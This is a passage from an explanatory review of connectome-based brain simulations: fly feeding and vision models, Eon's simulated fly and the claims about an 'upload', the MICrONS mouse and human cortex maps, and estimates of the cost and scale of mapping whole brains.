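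For example, a spike arriving through 100 excitatory synapses raises gᵢ by 27.5 millivolts. This input fades so quickly that the voltage rises by only about 4.3 millivolts, peaking after 9 milliseconds. The neuron needs a rise of 7 millivolts to fire, so it takes two such spikes arriving together. For a single spike to make a resting neuron fire, the connection would need at least 162 synapses. A typical connection in the map has fewer than ten, so most neurons in the model fire only when many inputs arrive close together.

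### Tests on feeding and grooming

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. The motor neuron MN9 lifts the proboscis's largest segment, so experimenters can see when MN9 is active. Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and make the fly extend its proboscis when stimulated. When the team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, all ten types responded. When the team stimulated each type separately in the model, eight of the ten activated MN9. The model did less well at identifying which types the fly needs for normal feeding. Silencing any one of five types reduces feeding in real flies, and the model clearly identified three of these.

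The fit to MN9 guaranteed that sugar would drive feeding in the model, so predictions about other tastes are better evidence. One group of taste neurons, Ir94e, responds to low levels of salt, and earlier work had suggested that it attracts flies. In the model, activating the group suppressed MN9. The model also predicted that a strong sugar signal would overcome this suppression, but not suppression by a bitter taste. Shiu and colleagues then activated both groups with light in living flies and confirmed both predictions.

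The team also tested the model on grooming, which uses a separate circuit. Flies clean their antennae when sensory neurons there detect a disturbance. Two groups of these neurons connect directly to a cell called aBN1, which can trigger grooming, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. In the model, only the first group strongly activated aBN1, and calcium imaging in flies gave the same result, although the synapse counts alone would suggest that both groups should activate it. The second group also excites three neurons in the model that inhibit aBN1. Silencing these three in the model allowed the second group to activate aBN1, but nobody has tried this in a fly.

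As a control, the researchers shuffled the connection weights, keeping the same overall distribution. Sugar-sensing neurons activated MN9 in every simulation with the real wiring but in only one of 100 shuffled networks, so similar statistics alone don't explain the result. But a complete shuffle destroys every pathway at once, so the control doesn't show how many errors in the map the model could tolerate.

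### What "91 percent" measures

Of the 164 predictions the team could test, 91 percent agreed with experiments. Most of these predictions came from one screen, in which the researchers used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one at a time, and watched for movement of the proboscis. The model predicted movement for 11 types, and activating 10 of them produced it. It predicted no movement for the other 95 and was wrong about four. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent.

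Only 14 of the 106 types moved the proboscis, so always predicting "no movement" would have scored 87 percent. The model was much more useful than that, since it found 10 of the 14 with one false alarm. Still, the 84 percent (about 49 of 58) that Shiu and colleagues give for the tests outside the screen is the fairer figure.

The results didn't depend on the exact strength of a synapse. Raising or lowering it by 30 percent, with the sensory input adjusted to compensate, left accuracy at 88 and 85 percent, respectively. Whether a synapse was excitatory or inhibitory mattered more. When the team treated glutamate as excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the share of false alarms in the screen rose from 1 to 16 percent.

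The model leaves out neuron shape, electrical synapses, neurons that don't spike, neuropeptides, and internal states such as hunger. Its neurons are also silent until something excites them, whereas many real neurons fire all the time. This probably explains one of its errors. Stimulating a cell type called Phantom makes a fly extend its proboscis, apparently by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron and so releasing the feeding circuit. In the model, that other neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it changes nothing.

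The model's second error was to predict that flies don't need a cell type called Usnea for feeding. Flies fed less when the team silenced Usnea, and also when it disabled a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides. Usnea may therefore depend on neuropeptide signals, which also made the worm's activity hard to predict from its wiring.

The fly model and the worm models faced very different tests, so the fly model's success doesn't contradict the poor results in the worm. Randi and colleagues asked how strongly each neuron in the worm's head responded to every other. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked yes-or-no questions about two well-studied circuits that link a sensation to a reflex. They warn that their model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be right, and they expect it to do badly wherever neuromodulators or constant inhibition are important. The worm atlas allows predictions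 to be tested across the worm's head, but nobody has tested the fly model's predictions in this way across the whole fly brain.

### Training the unknown numbers on a task

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, looked for values of the neurons' missing properties that would let the circuit perform its function, instead of giving every neuron the same values.

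They modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. Many neurons there don't spike, so the model uses smoothly varying voltages. In simplified form:

τ · dVᵢ/dt = V₀ − Vᵢ + light + Σⱼ s · a · nᵢⱼ · max(Vⱼ, 0)

The number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, nᵢⱼ, comes from electron microscopy, and the sign s comes mainly from data on transmitters and receptors. The time constant τ, the resting voltage V₀ and the strength of one synapse, a, are unknown. All neurons of a type share τ and V₀, and all connections between the same two types share a. This leaves 734 unknown numbers for a network of 45,669 neurons and 1.5 million connections.

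To find these numbers, the researchers trained the network on video clips to estimate how each part of the image was moving. A second, smaller network converted the first network's activity into the estimate. It received only one moment of activity at a time, so it couldn't detect motion without the fly circuit. The training used no recordings from neurons.

The researchers trained 50 versions and compared the best ten with the results of 26 published studies. Together, the ten correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light or to dark. They also reproduced the best-known finding about the circuit, that cells called T4 and T5 respond to motion in particular directions. Networks with the right wiring and signs but random values for the unknown numbers predicted the responses to light and dark well but those to the direction of motion poorly, so the latter also required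 training.

Training didn't produce a unique model. In some versions, a T4 cell that prefers upward motion in real flies preferred downward motion, although these versions did the task almost as well as the others. Marder's laboratory found the same problem in the lobster's stomach circuit. In the fly model, a single recording could help, because the versions with the correct T4 response also had the correct responses in two of the cells that feed into the T4 cell.

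The method works only if researchers know what a circuit is for, which they do for motion detection but not for much of the brain. The model also represents an individual fly's brain less closely than Shiu's model does. Lappalainen and colleagues assembled a local wiring pattern from pieces of two earlier maps and repeated it 721 times across the field of view, so every point in the model's eye has identical circuitry.

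### Eon's fly in a simulated body

In March 2026 Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of Eon Systems, posted a video on X of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon claimed to have connected "a complete fruit fly brain emulation" to a virtual body. The article also reported that Eon had mapped the fly's wiring itself. But in its technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), Eon credits FlyWire for the map and describes the work as "an integration effort" built from published models. Philip Shiu, now at Eon, was one of the five people who did the work.

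The program runs in steps of 15 milliseconds. In each step, it checks what the body is touching, activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model and computes the brain's response. It then converts the activity of a few output neurons into commands that move the body. The new position changes what the fly senses in the next step.

| Part of the demonstration | Where it came from |
|---|---|
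| Response of the brain to taste and dust | FlyWire's wiring, run with the model by Shiu and colleagues |
| Vision | The model by Lappalainen and colleagues, with little effect on behaviour |
| Link from the senses to the brain | Known sensory neurons, activated at rates set by hand |
| Link from the brain to the body | A few output neurons, with their effects set by hand |
| Leg movements in walking | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
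| Body | NeuroMechFly, a published model with 87 joints, in a physics simulator |

The brain model therefore influences when the fly turns, speeds up, grooms or eats, while separate controllers determine how its legs move. Eon compares the output neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let someone predict where the car will go without simulating the engine. The comparison is reasonable, but a fly has more than 1,000 neurons running from its brain to its nerve cord, and they work in groups. Eon used only a handful, and says it chose the strength of their effects somewhat arbitrarily.

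As with the simulated worms, realistic movement is little evidence that the brain model is right. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes another simulated fly that walks and flies convincingly under the control of an artificial network trained on the movements of real flies. With the same controllers, three written rules (turning towards the stronger taste, grooming when dusty and eating on reaching food) could also produce something similar to the behaviour in Eon's video. Eon could test how much the connectome contributes by running the same body with shuffled wiring, as Shiu and colleagues did for the brain alone. It could also silence neurons in the simulation and check whether the fly's behaviour changes as a real fly's does.

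Eon's technical account includes neither test and gives no figure for how accurately the simulated fly behaves, but Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) states that Eon reported "91% behavior accuracy". The number appears to come from Shiu's 2024 paper, in which experiments confirmed 91 percent of 164 predictions from a model with no body. Many of those predictions were about single neurons. In its announcement, reproduced in Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload*, Eon says the earlier model predicted motor behaviour with 95 percent accuracy. That matches the result of the proboscis screen, in which always predicting "no movement" would have scored 87 percent. Neither figure measures how accurately the fly in the video walks or grooms.

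### Whether it was an upload

Some posts on X presented the video as digital consciousness or "mind uploading". Eon and outside researchers said it was not proof of consciousness, according to AIDIRECTORY's *Eon Systems shows a virtual fruit fly body*. Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist at Janelia who worked on the male map, called the "fly upload" video misleading in a statement on X. He described the map as an important milestone for researchers who are still trying to understand how a fly's brain produces its behaviour.

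Eon concedes that the demonstration does not yet prove that wiring alone is enough to reproduce everything a fly does. It lists learning, hormones and most internal states as missing, and says that reproducing a wide range of behaviour will probably require more recordings and more training. It calls the fly a platform for research and demonstration, and says it is drafting a framework for specifying how faithful an emulation or upload is.

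These concessions are hard to reconcile with the word "upload", which most readers would take to mean that a particular animal's mind now runs on a computer. The wiring comes from one particular fly, but the model can't learn and doesn't represent hunger or arousal. "Emulation" is easier to defend for the brain model alone. It meets most of the requirements that Zanichelli and colleagues list for a minimal brain emulation, since it includes nearly all the neurons, uses measured wiring and produces individual spikes. It lacks the required diversity of cell types, because its neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit other neurons. Its accuracy is known mainly for feeding and grooming, which are also two of the main behaviours in the video.

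The male map includes the nerve cord, so modellers can follow signals from the brain to the motor neurons of the legs. This could replace the link set by hand, one of the demonstration's weakest parts, and Eon names it as a useful next step. *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* (Pinheiro, 2026) reports that hobbyists have already used the male map, with neurons like those in Shiu's model, to control characters in Minecraft, Doom and other games. A scientific version would also need measurements of how strongly each motor neuron moves its muscle, and recordings from walking flies to compare with the simulated nerve cord.

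## One cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

As of 2025, the MICrONS project (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) had produced the largest map that combines wiring and activity in a single mammal. Its researchers recorded about 76,000 neurons in the visual cortex of a living mouse, then used electron microscopes to map a block of the same tissue containing about 523 million synapses. When they published the results in ten papers in April 2025, they had proofread the axons of only about 2 percent of the neurons.

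In 1979 Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA, said it was no use asking for things like the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain and the firing of all its neurons. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, call their data a first draft of this. The block of tissue measured 1.3 by 0.87 by 0.82 millimetres in the living animal, or 0.93 cubic millimetres, about 0.2 percent of a mouse brain.

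IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, backed the project. It took seven years, according to *The MICrONS Project*, a college library guide. Bae and colleagues don't give a total cost, but they rank labour as the largest marginal cost of producing such data, followed by computing for the segmentation and then the tape that carries the slices.

### From a living mouse to two petabytes of images

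The work began at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston, where researchers operated on 31 mice whose neurons carried a fluorescent calcium indicator and chose one male, partly for the quality of its stained tissue. In sessions over six days, they held its head still while it walked on a treadmill and watched film clips, sports videos and computer-generated patterns. They repeated six of the clips ten times in every session to measure how reliably each neuron responded.

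The microscope could image only a few depths at a time, so the map of activity combines 14 scans, most of which read each neuron about six times a second. Many neurons appeared in more than one scan. After removing duplicates, the team estimated it had recorded 75,909 neurons across four visual areas. All were excitatory, because the inhibitory neurons did not carry the indicator. The team also injected a dye that made the blood vessels visible, so they could later serve as landmarks.

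The mouse then travelled by air freight to the Allen Institute in Seattle, where technicians pumped fixative through its blood vessels to preserve the brain. They stained the tissue with osmium and lead, heavy metals that make cell membranes stand out in an electron microscope, and embedded it in resin. A machine cut the block into 27,972 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick, and collected them on tape.

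People watched the cutting in shifts around the clock for 12 days, ready to stop the machine. Software can usually follow an axon across one missing slice, but several missing in a row can make a thin axon impossible to trace. Because of two accidents of this kind, one in which the knife bumped the block, the team left out more than a quarter of the slices. A later change of knife split the remaining slices into two parts, of about 35 and 65 percent. The team processed the parts separately and has proofread only the larger one.

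Five automated electron microscopes imaged the slices at a resolution of about 4 nanometres. The imaging took about six months and produced two petabytes (two million gigabytes) of data.

### From images to neurons

Each slice consists of almost 5,000 separate images. Researchers at Princeton University precisely aligned the stitched slices using neural networks that estimated how far each pixel had shifted from one slice to the next. This straightened the tissue around cracks and folds but could not recover anything hidden inside a fold. Large folds were the main cause of errors in the finished map.

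In the next step, segmentation, a network estimated how likely neighbouring points in the image were to belong to the same cell. Software grouped points with high scores into fragments, then joined fragments whose shared boundary had a high average score. A boundary that averages 0.95, for example, probably runs through the inside of one cell, while an average of 0.1 suggests a membrane between two.

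Another network detected 523.6 million synapses and assigned each one a sending and a receiving cell. The team checked it against 8,611 hand-marked synapses. About 96 percent of its detections were real, and it found 89 percent of the real synapses. The block therefore probably contains about 565 million synapses (523.6 million × 0.96 / 0.89).

Segmentation worked much better for dendrites than for axons, which are thinner. Before any proofreading, about 99 percent of the synapses assigned to a neuron's dendrites belonged to that neuron. MICrONS Explorer's *Proofreading and Data Quality*, a guide on the project's website, warns users not to trust the connections of unproofread axons. But because the dendrites are already segmented accurately, proofreading one axon is enough to identify most of the cells it contacts. Proofreading 94 excitatory axons identified contacts with 20,112 different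 neurons.

Proofreaders remove false mergers first, because these add connections that don't exist. They then repair the splits to extend the axon, which takes longer. An axon needs between 100 and 1,000 edits, and a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 axon extensions a week. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that proofreading the local axon of one excitatory neuron takes 40 hours.

By September 2024, people and software had made just over a million edits. Researchers have since begun using experts' past corrections to train automated proofreaders, as in *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (2026).

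### How many neurons are finished

The larger part of the block has 84,035 individually segmented neurons. In September 2024, 1,433 of them, or 1.7 percent, had proofread axons. MICrONS Explorer's *Data Release notes for the Cubic Millimeter (MM^3) Dataset* reports that the next three releases extended the axons of 350, 250 and 250 cells. If none of these cells had already been counted, the total would have reached 2,283, or 2.7 percent. MICrONS Explorer lists further additions in June 2026 but gives no new total.

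Even these figures overstate how much is finished. Zanichelli and colleagues describe about 1,700 neurons in the January 2025 release as fully proofread, but the project's count includes axons that are free of false mergers but still incomplete. Bae and colleagues mention 85 excitatory neurons whose axons and dendrites the team traced in full, about 0.1 percent of the total. At 40 hours each, finishing the remaining axons in the larger part would take more than 1,600 years of full-time work.

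Proofreading an axon does not identify every cell it connects to. One fully proofread neuron had 1,412 outgoing synapses, and a quarter of them ended on fragments of dendrite that nobody had connected to a cell.

### Matching recorded cells to mapped cells

Tissue shrinks and bends during preparation, so a neuron's position in the living brain doesn't directly give its position in the map. Experts identified almost 3,000 landmarks, mostly cell bodies and branching blood vessels, in images of both the living brain and the prepared tissue. Software used these landmarks to calculate how the tissue had deformed, with an average error of 3.8 micrometres.

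Neurons lie so close together that this error can cause a recording to be matched to the wrong one. Experts therefore compared the surroundings of each cell and matched 15,439 neurons by hand. Two automatic methods, one of which used only the pattern of blood vessels, extended the matching. They gave the same match for 29,620 neurons, and such matches agreed with the experts' 89 percent of the time. A modeller who uses these matches can therefore expect about one recording in nine to belong to a different cell.

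### Whether similar neurons connect

Earlier studies had found that neurons in the visual cortex connect more often if they respond to similar things. This could happen simply because similar neurons lie near one another. Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, used the MICrONS map to test that explanation. They took 148 recorded neurons with proofread axons and compared each with three groups of other neurons:

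- those that received at least one synapse from it (4,811 across all 148),
- those with a dendrite within 5 micrometres of its axon but no synapse, and
- those in the same region whose dendrites never came that close.

They measured the similarity of two neurons by correlating their responses to 250 video clips, as predicted by a network trained on the recordings. They got the same main results when they used the recorded responses instead.

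Connected neurons were the most similar, followed by neurons that came close without connecting, and then by those that never came close. The same order appeared within the primary visual cortex, within the higher visual areas and in both directions between them. Similar neurons therefore connect more often than proximity predicts. There is also a lot of room for selection among nearby neurons, since axons in the primary visual cortex formed only about 1.1 synapses per millimetre of dendrite within 5 micrometres of them.

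Ding and colleagues then separated what a neuron responds to from where in the visual field it responds. Axons tended to run alongside the dendrites of neurons that were similar in either respect. But once an axon was close to a dendrite, a synapse was generally more likely only if the two neurons responded to similar features.

Synapses between similar neurons were also slightly larger. The reported correlation of 0.032 means similarity explains about 0.1 percent of the variation in size. The paper's significance test implies a correlation closer to 0.12, which would still explain little more than 1 percent. Either correlation is too weak to predict the strength of a particular synapse from the similarity of the two neurons it connects.

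The evidence comes from one mouse, and the researchers chose neurons that responded well to visual stimuli. The study also did not reproduce an earlier finding that connected neurons in the upper layers of the primary visual cortex prefer lines at more similar angles than unconnected neighbours do. Both groups preferred similar angles, which Ding and colleagues attribute to the block's location in an area where many neurons share that preference.

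The result shows a gap in models that infer wiring from proximity, such as Blue Brain's. Some of the preference for similar neurons comes from the paths that axons take, and a model with the animal's own axons would reproduce that part. But Blue Brain copied its axons from other animals, and its software removed surplus contacts without regard to what the cells responded to. Modellers could add a rule that favours connections between similar neurons, but they would first need to know what each neuron responds to, which is one of the things an emulation is supposed to predict.

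### How inhibitory cells select their targets

Schneider-Mizell, Bodor and colleagues (2025), in *Inhibitory specificity from a connectomic census of mouse visual cortex*, studied a 100-micrometre-wide column within the block, running through all the cortical layers. They included all 1,352 neurons with a nucleus inside the column, roughly 160 of them inhibitory. Proofreaders traced the inhibitory axons into every major region the axons reached, but did not follow every branch to its tip. The data can therefore show which types of cell an inhibitory neuron preferentially targets, but cannot rule out a connection between two particular cells.

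Inhibitory cells differed in which part of a target neuron they contacted. Some formed synapses on or near the cell body and others on the outer dendrites, while a third group mainly contacted other inhibitory cells. Many also connected preferentially to certain types of excitatory neuron. The Transmitter's *Inhibitory cells work in concert to orchestrate neuronal activity in mouse brain* reports that inhibitory cells from very different groups can target the same type of neuron, one near the cell body and another further out. MICrONS Explorer's *cortical mm3* lists 20 such patterns of connection.

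A model based on proximity has no mechanism for producing these preferences. Layer 5, for example, contains at least three types of excitatory neuron. If an inhibitory axon passes near the dendrites of all three, the model will connect it to each in proportion to the number of near-contacts, but a real axon may strongly favour one type.

Modellers can add rules for which part of a cell can receive synapses, but these don't always work. Chandelier cells, one kind of inhibitory neuron, form synapses only on the first stretch of another neuron's axon. When Reimann and colleagues excluded all other contacts for these cells from their rat model, two types of chandelier cell had too few contacts left to reach the measured number of synapses.

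Still, preferences for cell types are easier to build into a model than preferences for similar responses, because researchers can measure cell-type preferences in one block of tissue and apply them elsewhere. The model in *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* already does something like this. It takes the number of synapses per connection from MICrONS and connection probabilities from a second mapped block of mouse visual cortex.

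Rules of this kind work better in a fly than in a mouse. Bae and colleagues point out that a cell type in the fly often has only a few neurons, which respond in much the same way in every animal. A single type in the mouse cortex has a huge number of neurons that respond to different things, so a model that gets every type right could still connect the wrong neurons.

### A cubic millimetre of human cortex

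A group led by Jeff Lichtman at Harvard and Viren Jain at Google mapped a similar volume of human brain. Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues published the map in *Science* in May 2024, in *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*. The tissue came from the left temporal lobe of a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy. Surgeons had to remove it to reach a damaged area underneath and would otherwise have discarded it. It looked normal under a light microscope, but the researchers can't rule out subtle effects of long-term epilepsy or the drugs used to treat it.

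| | Mouse sample | Human sample |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 0.93 mm³ | 1.05 mm³ |
| Shortest side | 0.82 mm | 0.17 mm |
| Slices cut | 27,972 | 5,019 |
| Image data | 2 petabytes | 1.4 petabytes |
| Neurons | about 120,000 | about 16,000 |
| Synapses detected | 524 million | 150 million |
| Neurons recorded in life | about 76,000 | none |

The human sample has about an eighth as many neurons per cubic millimetre as the mouse sample, so mapping it requires imaging far more tissue per neuron. The researchers cut a wide, thin slab to include all the layers of the cortex, which is thicker in humans than in mice. Because the slab is thin, many dendrites and axons extend beyond it. The nearly cubic mouse block is better for studying local circuits because it contains the whole dendritic tree of neurons near its centre.

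Google's *A Browsable Petascale Reconstruction of the Human Cortex* (2021) announced the first release of the data, with 104 proofread cells, or 0.65 percent of the neurons. The *Science* paper three years later reported the same number. Each cell needed an average of 504 corrections for splits and 257 for mergers. At that rate, proofreading all 16,000 neurons would take about 12 million corrections. Letting the software join fragments more readily would have reduced the number of splits but produced more false mergers. The software also missed 35 percent of inhibitory synapses and 11 percent of excitatory ones.

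Most connections in the sample consisted of very few synapses, but rare ones had up to 50. A model that gives every connection the average number of synapses would leave out the rare ones, which may have an unusually strong effect on the receiving cell.

The sample's share of a human brain depends on the measure. By volume, it is roughly one part in a million, since the sample is 1.05 cubic millimetres and a human brain is 1 to 1.5 million. By number of neurons, it is one part in 5.4 million, or 16,000 out of 86 billion. The share by neurons is smaller because the cerebellum is so densely packed with them. The sample has one-millionth as many neurons as the human cortex, which has 16 billion.

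## What a whole mouse or human brain map would cost

With 2023 technology, a synapse-level map of a whole mouse brain would have cost roughly $8 billion to $22 billion, based on estimates in *Scaling up connectomics*, a report by the research charity Wellcome. Most of the money would have paid people to correct software's mistakes in tracing neurons. Developers of newer methods now expect to map a mouse brain for $100 million or less, but they are extrapolating from tests on tiny pieces of brain. Even an optimistic estimate for a human brain is about $100 billion.

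### The 2023 estimate for a mouse

Schons gives the Wellcome report's main figures. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running in parallel for about five years. Proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole job could take 17 years. In *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (2024), Andrew Payne of E11 Bio, a non-profit developing a cheaper method, cites the same report's estimate of a further $400 million a year for two years to align the images and segment them into neurons. He writes that proofreading accounts for more than 95 percent of the total, which is about right at the top of the proofreading range, but the share is about 87 percent at the bottom.

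Wellcome estimates that proofreading a mouse brain with existing tools would take around 100,000 person-years. If the proofreading cost $7 billion to $21 billion, each person-year would cost $70,000 to $210,000. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so at 2,000 working hours a year, each neuron would take just under three hours and cost $100 to $300.

Three hours is far less than the 40 hours that Zanichelli and colleagues cite for the local axon of one excitatory neuron in the MICrONS sample of mouse cortex. Those axons are among the hardest to trace, though, and more than half of a mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum, where most cells are tiny. An average of three hours is therefore possible, but only if the easy neurons greatly outnumber the hard ones.

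Proofreaders' pay also makes a large difference to the cost. Zanichelli and colleagues assume that outsourced proofreaders earn $10 an hour, so 40 hours of proofreading cost $400. At that wage, Wellcome's 100,000 person-years would cost $2 billion. This may help explain why Zanichelli and colleagues cite the Wellcome report for a proofreading bill of "upwards of $1 billion", while Schons takes a minimum of $7 billion from the same report. A reconstruction service can charge $500 to $1,000 per neuron, and Schons uses $1,000 for rodents. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* simplifies Wellcome's estimate to $10 billion and 15 years.

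The table multiplies several prices by the number of neurons in each brain. It covers proofreading only.

| Price per neuron | Basis | Mouse (70 million neurons) | Human (86 billion neurons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | High estimate for rodents | $70 billion | $86 trillion |
| $400 | 40 hours at $10 an hour | $28 billion | $34 trillion |
| $100 | Experts' near-term target for difficult mouse neurons | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
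| $80 | Fivefold gain in efficiency on newer mouse images | $5.6 billion | $6.9 trillion |
| $5 | $400 divided by 84, the best reported gain from software | $350 million | $430 billion |

Dividing a budget by the number of neurons gives the price that a project would have to reach:

- $1 billion / 70 million = about $14 per mouse neuron
- $100 billion / 86 billion = about $1.16 per human neuron

Zanichelli and colleagues use these two budgets as thresholds for a whole-brain map. They show the full cost per neuron falling from about $16,000 for the worm in 1986 towards about $1 by 2030. Schons sets a much harder target of one cent per human neuron, or about $1 billion for a human map.

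At the 2023 estimates, imaging costs $3 to $4 per mouse neuron, and alignment and segmentation cost about $11. These steps would use up a $1 billion budget for a whole mouse brain before proofreading began, so better proofreading software alone would not bring the cost down to $1 billion.

A human brain is too large to proofread by hand. In the mapped sample of human cortex, experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting each neuron. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates that a whole brain would take roughly 300 billion hours at this rate. That is a year of full-time work for 150 million people.

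### How many microscopes

Estimates of the number of microscopes needed also vary, mostly because they are based on different working speeds. The common starting point is a mouse brain rounded up to 500 cubic millimetres and divided into voxels, or three-dimensional pixels, 10 nanometres wide. One millimetre spans 100,000 voxels, so a cubic millimetre contains 10^15 and the whole brain contains 5 × 10^17.

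The fastest electron microscopes split their beam into 91 smaller ones that scan side by side. They can record up to 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts. After allowing for maintenance and changes of sample, Zanichelli and colleagues put the average at 100 million to 200 million. At the higher speed, 20 microscopes would need

5 × 10^17 / (20 × 2 × 10^8) = 1.25 × 10^8 seconds, or about four years.

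Wellcome's figure of five years with 20 microscopes implies that each microscope would image about 160 million voxels a second, which is within the same range. At 100 million voxels a second, finishing in five years would take 32 microscopes.

Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate that the work would take 40 to 50 microscopes five years, based on a project that will use two microscopes to image up to 10 cubic millimetres. A whole mouse brain is 50 times larger, so scaling up in proportion would require 100 microscopes. The lower figure makes sense if the two machines spend less than half of the five-year project imaging. UIC Today's *Super-fast microscopes may help researchers map entire mouse brain* gives an estimate of up to 60 years with current technology. A single microscope at 200 million voxels a second would need 79 years, so this estimate probably assumes a laboratory with very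 few machines.

The imaging budget depends on keeping the microscopes busy. Advanced microscopes cost between $0.5 million and $10 million to buy, and about as much again to maintain over three to five years. Wellcome's estimate allows $10 million to $15 million per microscope, which is reasonable for a dedicated facility. But microscope time can cost $1,000 to $5,000 an hour. At those rates, running twenty microscopes continuously for five years, or about 877,000 hours in total, would cost at least $877 million.

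Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that mapping a human brain would take 30,000 electron microscopes ten years. At the same purchase prices, the microscopes alone would cost between $15 billion and $300 billion.

### Storing the images

At two bytes per voxel, 5 × 10^17 voxels take up 10^18 bytes, or one exabyte. *The Mind of a Mouse* (Abbott, Bock and colleagues, 2020) gives the same figure, roughly a million terabytes. Schons reports half as much from the Wellcome study, 500 petabytes, which would fit one byte per voxel. Resolution matters more than the number of bytes per voxel. With voxels 25 nanometres wide instead of 10, the total falls by a factor of 2.5³, or about 16, to 64 petabytes. However, connectomics researchers usually want voxels of 10 to 20 nanometres to identify synapses reliably.

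Payne writes that keeping one mouse brain's raw images in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion. If storage costs two cents per gigabyte a month, an exabyte costs $20 million a month and passes $1 billion after a little over four years. Compression could greatly reduce the cost. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a program called EM-compressor has shrunk electron-microscope images by a factor of up to 128 without harming the later tracing of neurons. At that ratio, the mouse images would fit into about 8 petabytes, four times as much as the MICrONS data.

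The finished wiring diagram takes up far less space than the images used to make it. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* (Scheffer et al., 2020) reports that 26 trillion voxels of fly brain, at one byte each, could be reduced to a 26-megabyte file summarising the connections, a millionth of the size. MICrONS detected about 523 million synapses in roughly one cubic millimetre of mouse brain. If the whole mouse brain were that dense, listing every synapse at 16 bytes each would take about 4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

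Deleting the images after the first segmentation would still be risky, because better software could extract more from them later and nobody yet knows which details an emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect early projects to keep enough data to show structures inside the cells, such as the packets of neurotransmitter at a synapse.

A human brain contains about 1.2 × 10^21 voxels of this size. At two bytes each, they would take 2.4 zettabytes, about 15 percent of the world's estimated storage capacity in 2025. Compression by a factor of 128 would reduce this to 19 exabytes. To image the brain in a year, the microscopes would have to send 600 terabits a second, or about 5 after compression. Google has built networks inside its data centres that carry 13,000 terabits a second, so moving the data is feasible if the computers are next to the microscopes.

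### Software that proofreads

Google released PATHFINDER, the most promising proofreading software for mouse tissue, in May 2025. It first proposes many ways of joining fragments into neurons. A second network then uses a larger area to assess whether each proposed shape is plausible. This network was trained on thousands of neurons that people had checked, so it can recognise realistic branching patterns, curves and proportions. In tests on the axons in a sample of mouse cortex, PATHFINDER made about a tenth as many errors as the previous best method. Its developers calculated that a proofreader could cover up to 84 times as much tissue in an hour as earlier estimates for a whole mouse brain had assumed.

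Schons gives the new rate as 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. A mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10^11 cubic micrometres, so it would take about 7.4 million hours, or 3,700 person-years. Later work at Google points to a similar total. *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026) describes adding artificial neuron shapes to PATHFINDER's training data. Google Research reported that this reduced errors by 4.4 percent and would save 157 person-years of proofreading on a mouse brain. If proofreading time falls in proportion to errors, the total before the improvement was 157 / 0.044, or about 3,600 person-years.

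This is about 27 times less than Wellcome's 100,000 person-years. The 84-fold gain is larger because it is measured against a slower rate, 800 cubic micrometres an hour, at which the whole brain would take more than 300,000 person-years. The $5 in the table is only a rough guide because it applies the 84-fold gain to a third starting point, the 40 hours for a MICrONS axon. At the pay implied by Wellcome's figures, 3,700 person-years would cost about $260 million to $780 million, or $4 to $11 per neuron.

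PATHFINDER's result comes from unusually good images, and Zanichelli and colleagues caution that it still needs to be tested on other samples and microscopes. A whole brain would include damaged slices and tissue that looks quite different from cortex. In April 2026 Januszewski and Rieger still described reconstructing entire mammalian brains as "far out of reach".

Software has also reduced the work of mapping fly brains. In *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a program on corrections people had made to the map of the male fly. The program could deliver 90 percent of the value of one guided proofreading task at 20 percent of the cost. In a second test, it attached 200,000 loose fragments to neurons, which would have taken one person four years. This raised the completeness of the fly's connections by only 1.3 percentage points, because most loose fragments carry few synapses.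 The last part of a map is expensive even with automation, so the price of a connectome depends heavily on how complete it has to be.

### Barcodes, light microscopes and X-rays

E11 Bio is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart. In its method, PRISM, viruses carry the genes for 18 marker proteins into the brain, and each neuron makes a random selection of them, which serves as its barcode. Each protein is either present or absent, so there are 2^18 = 262,144 possible barcodes. To read them, technicians expand the tissue, stain it for a few of the proteins at a time and image it after each round. If an axon disappears at a damaged slice, software can search for the same barcode on the other side.

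The PRISM team tested its barcodes on about 0.01 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, barcodes made automatic tracing eight times more accurate than a single colour did, and the software could match fragments across gaps of hundreds of micrometres. A mouse brain is 50,000 times larger than the test sample. In December 2024 Payne planned to increase both the volume and the number of barcodes roughly tenfold each year. At that rate, E11 could map a whole mouse brain within about five years if it met the target every year.

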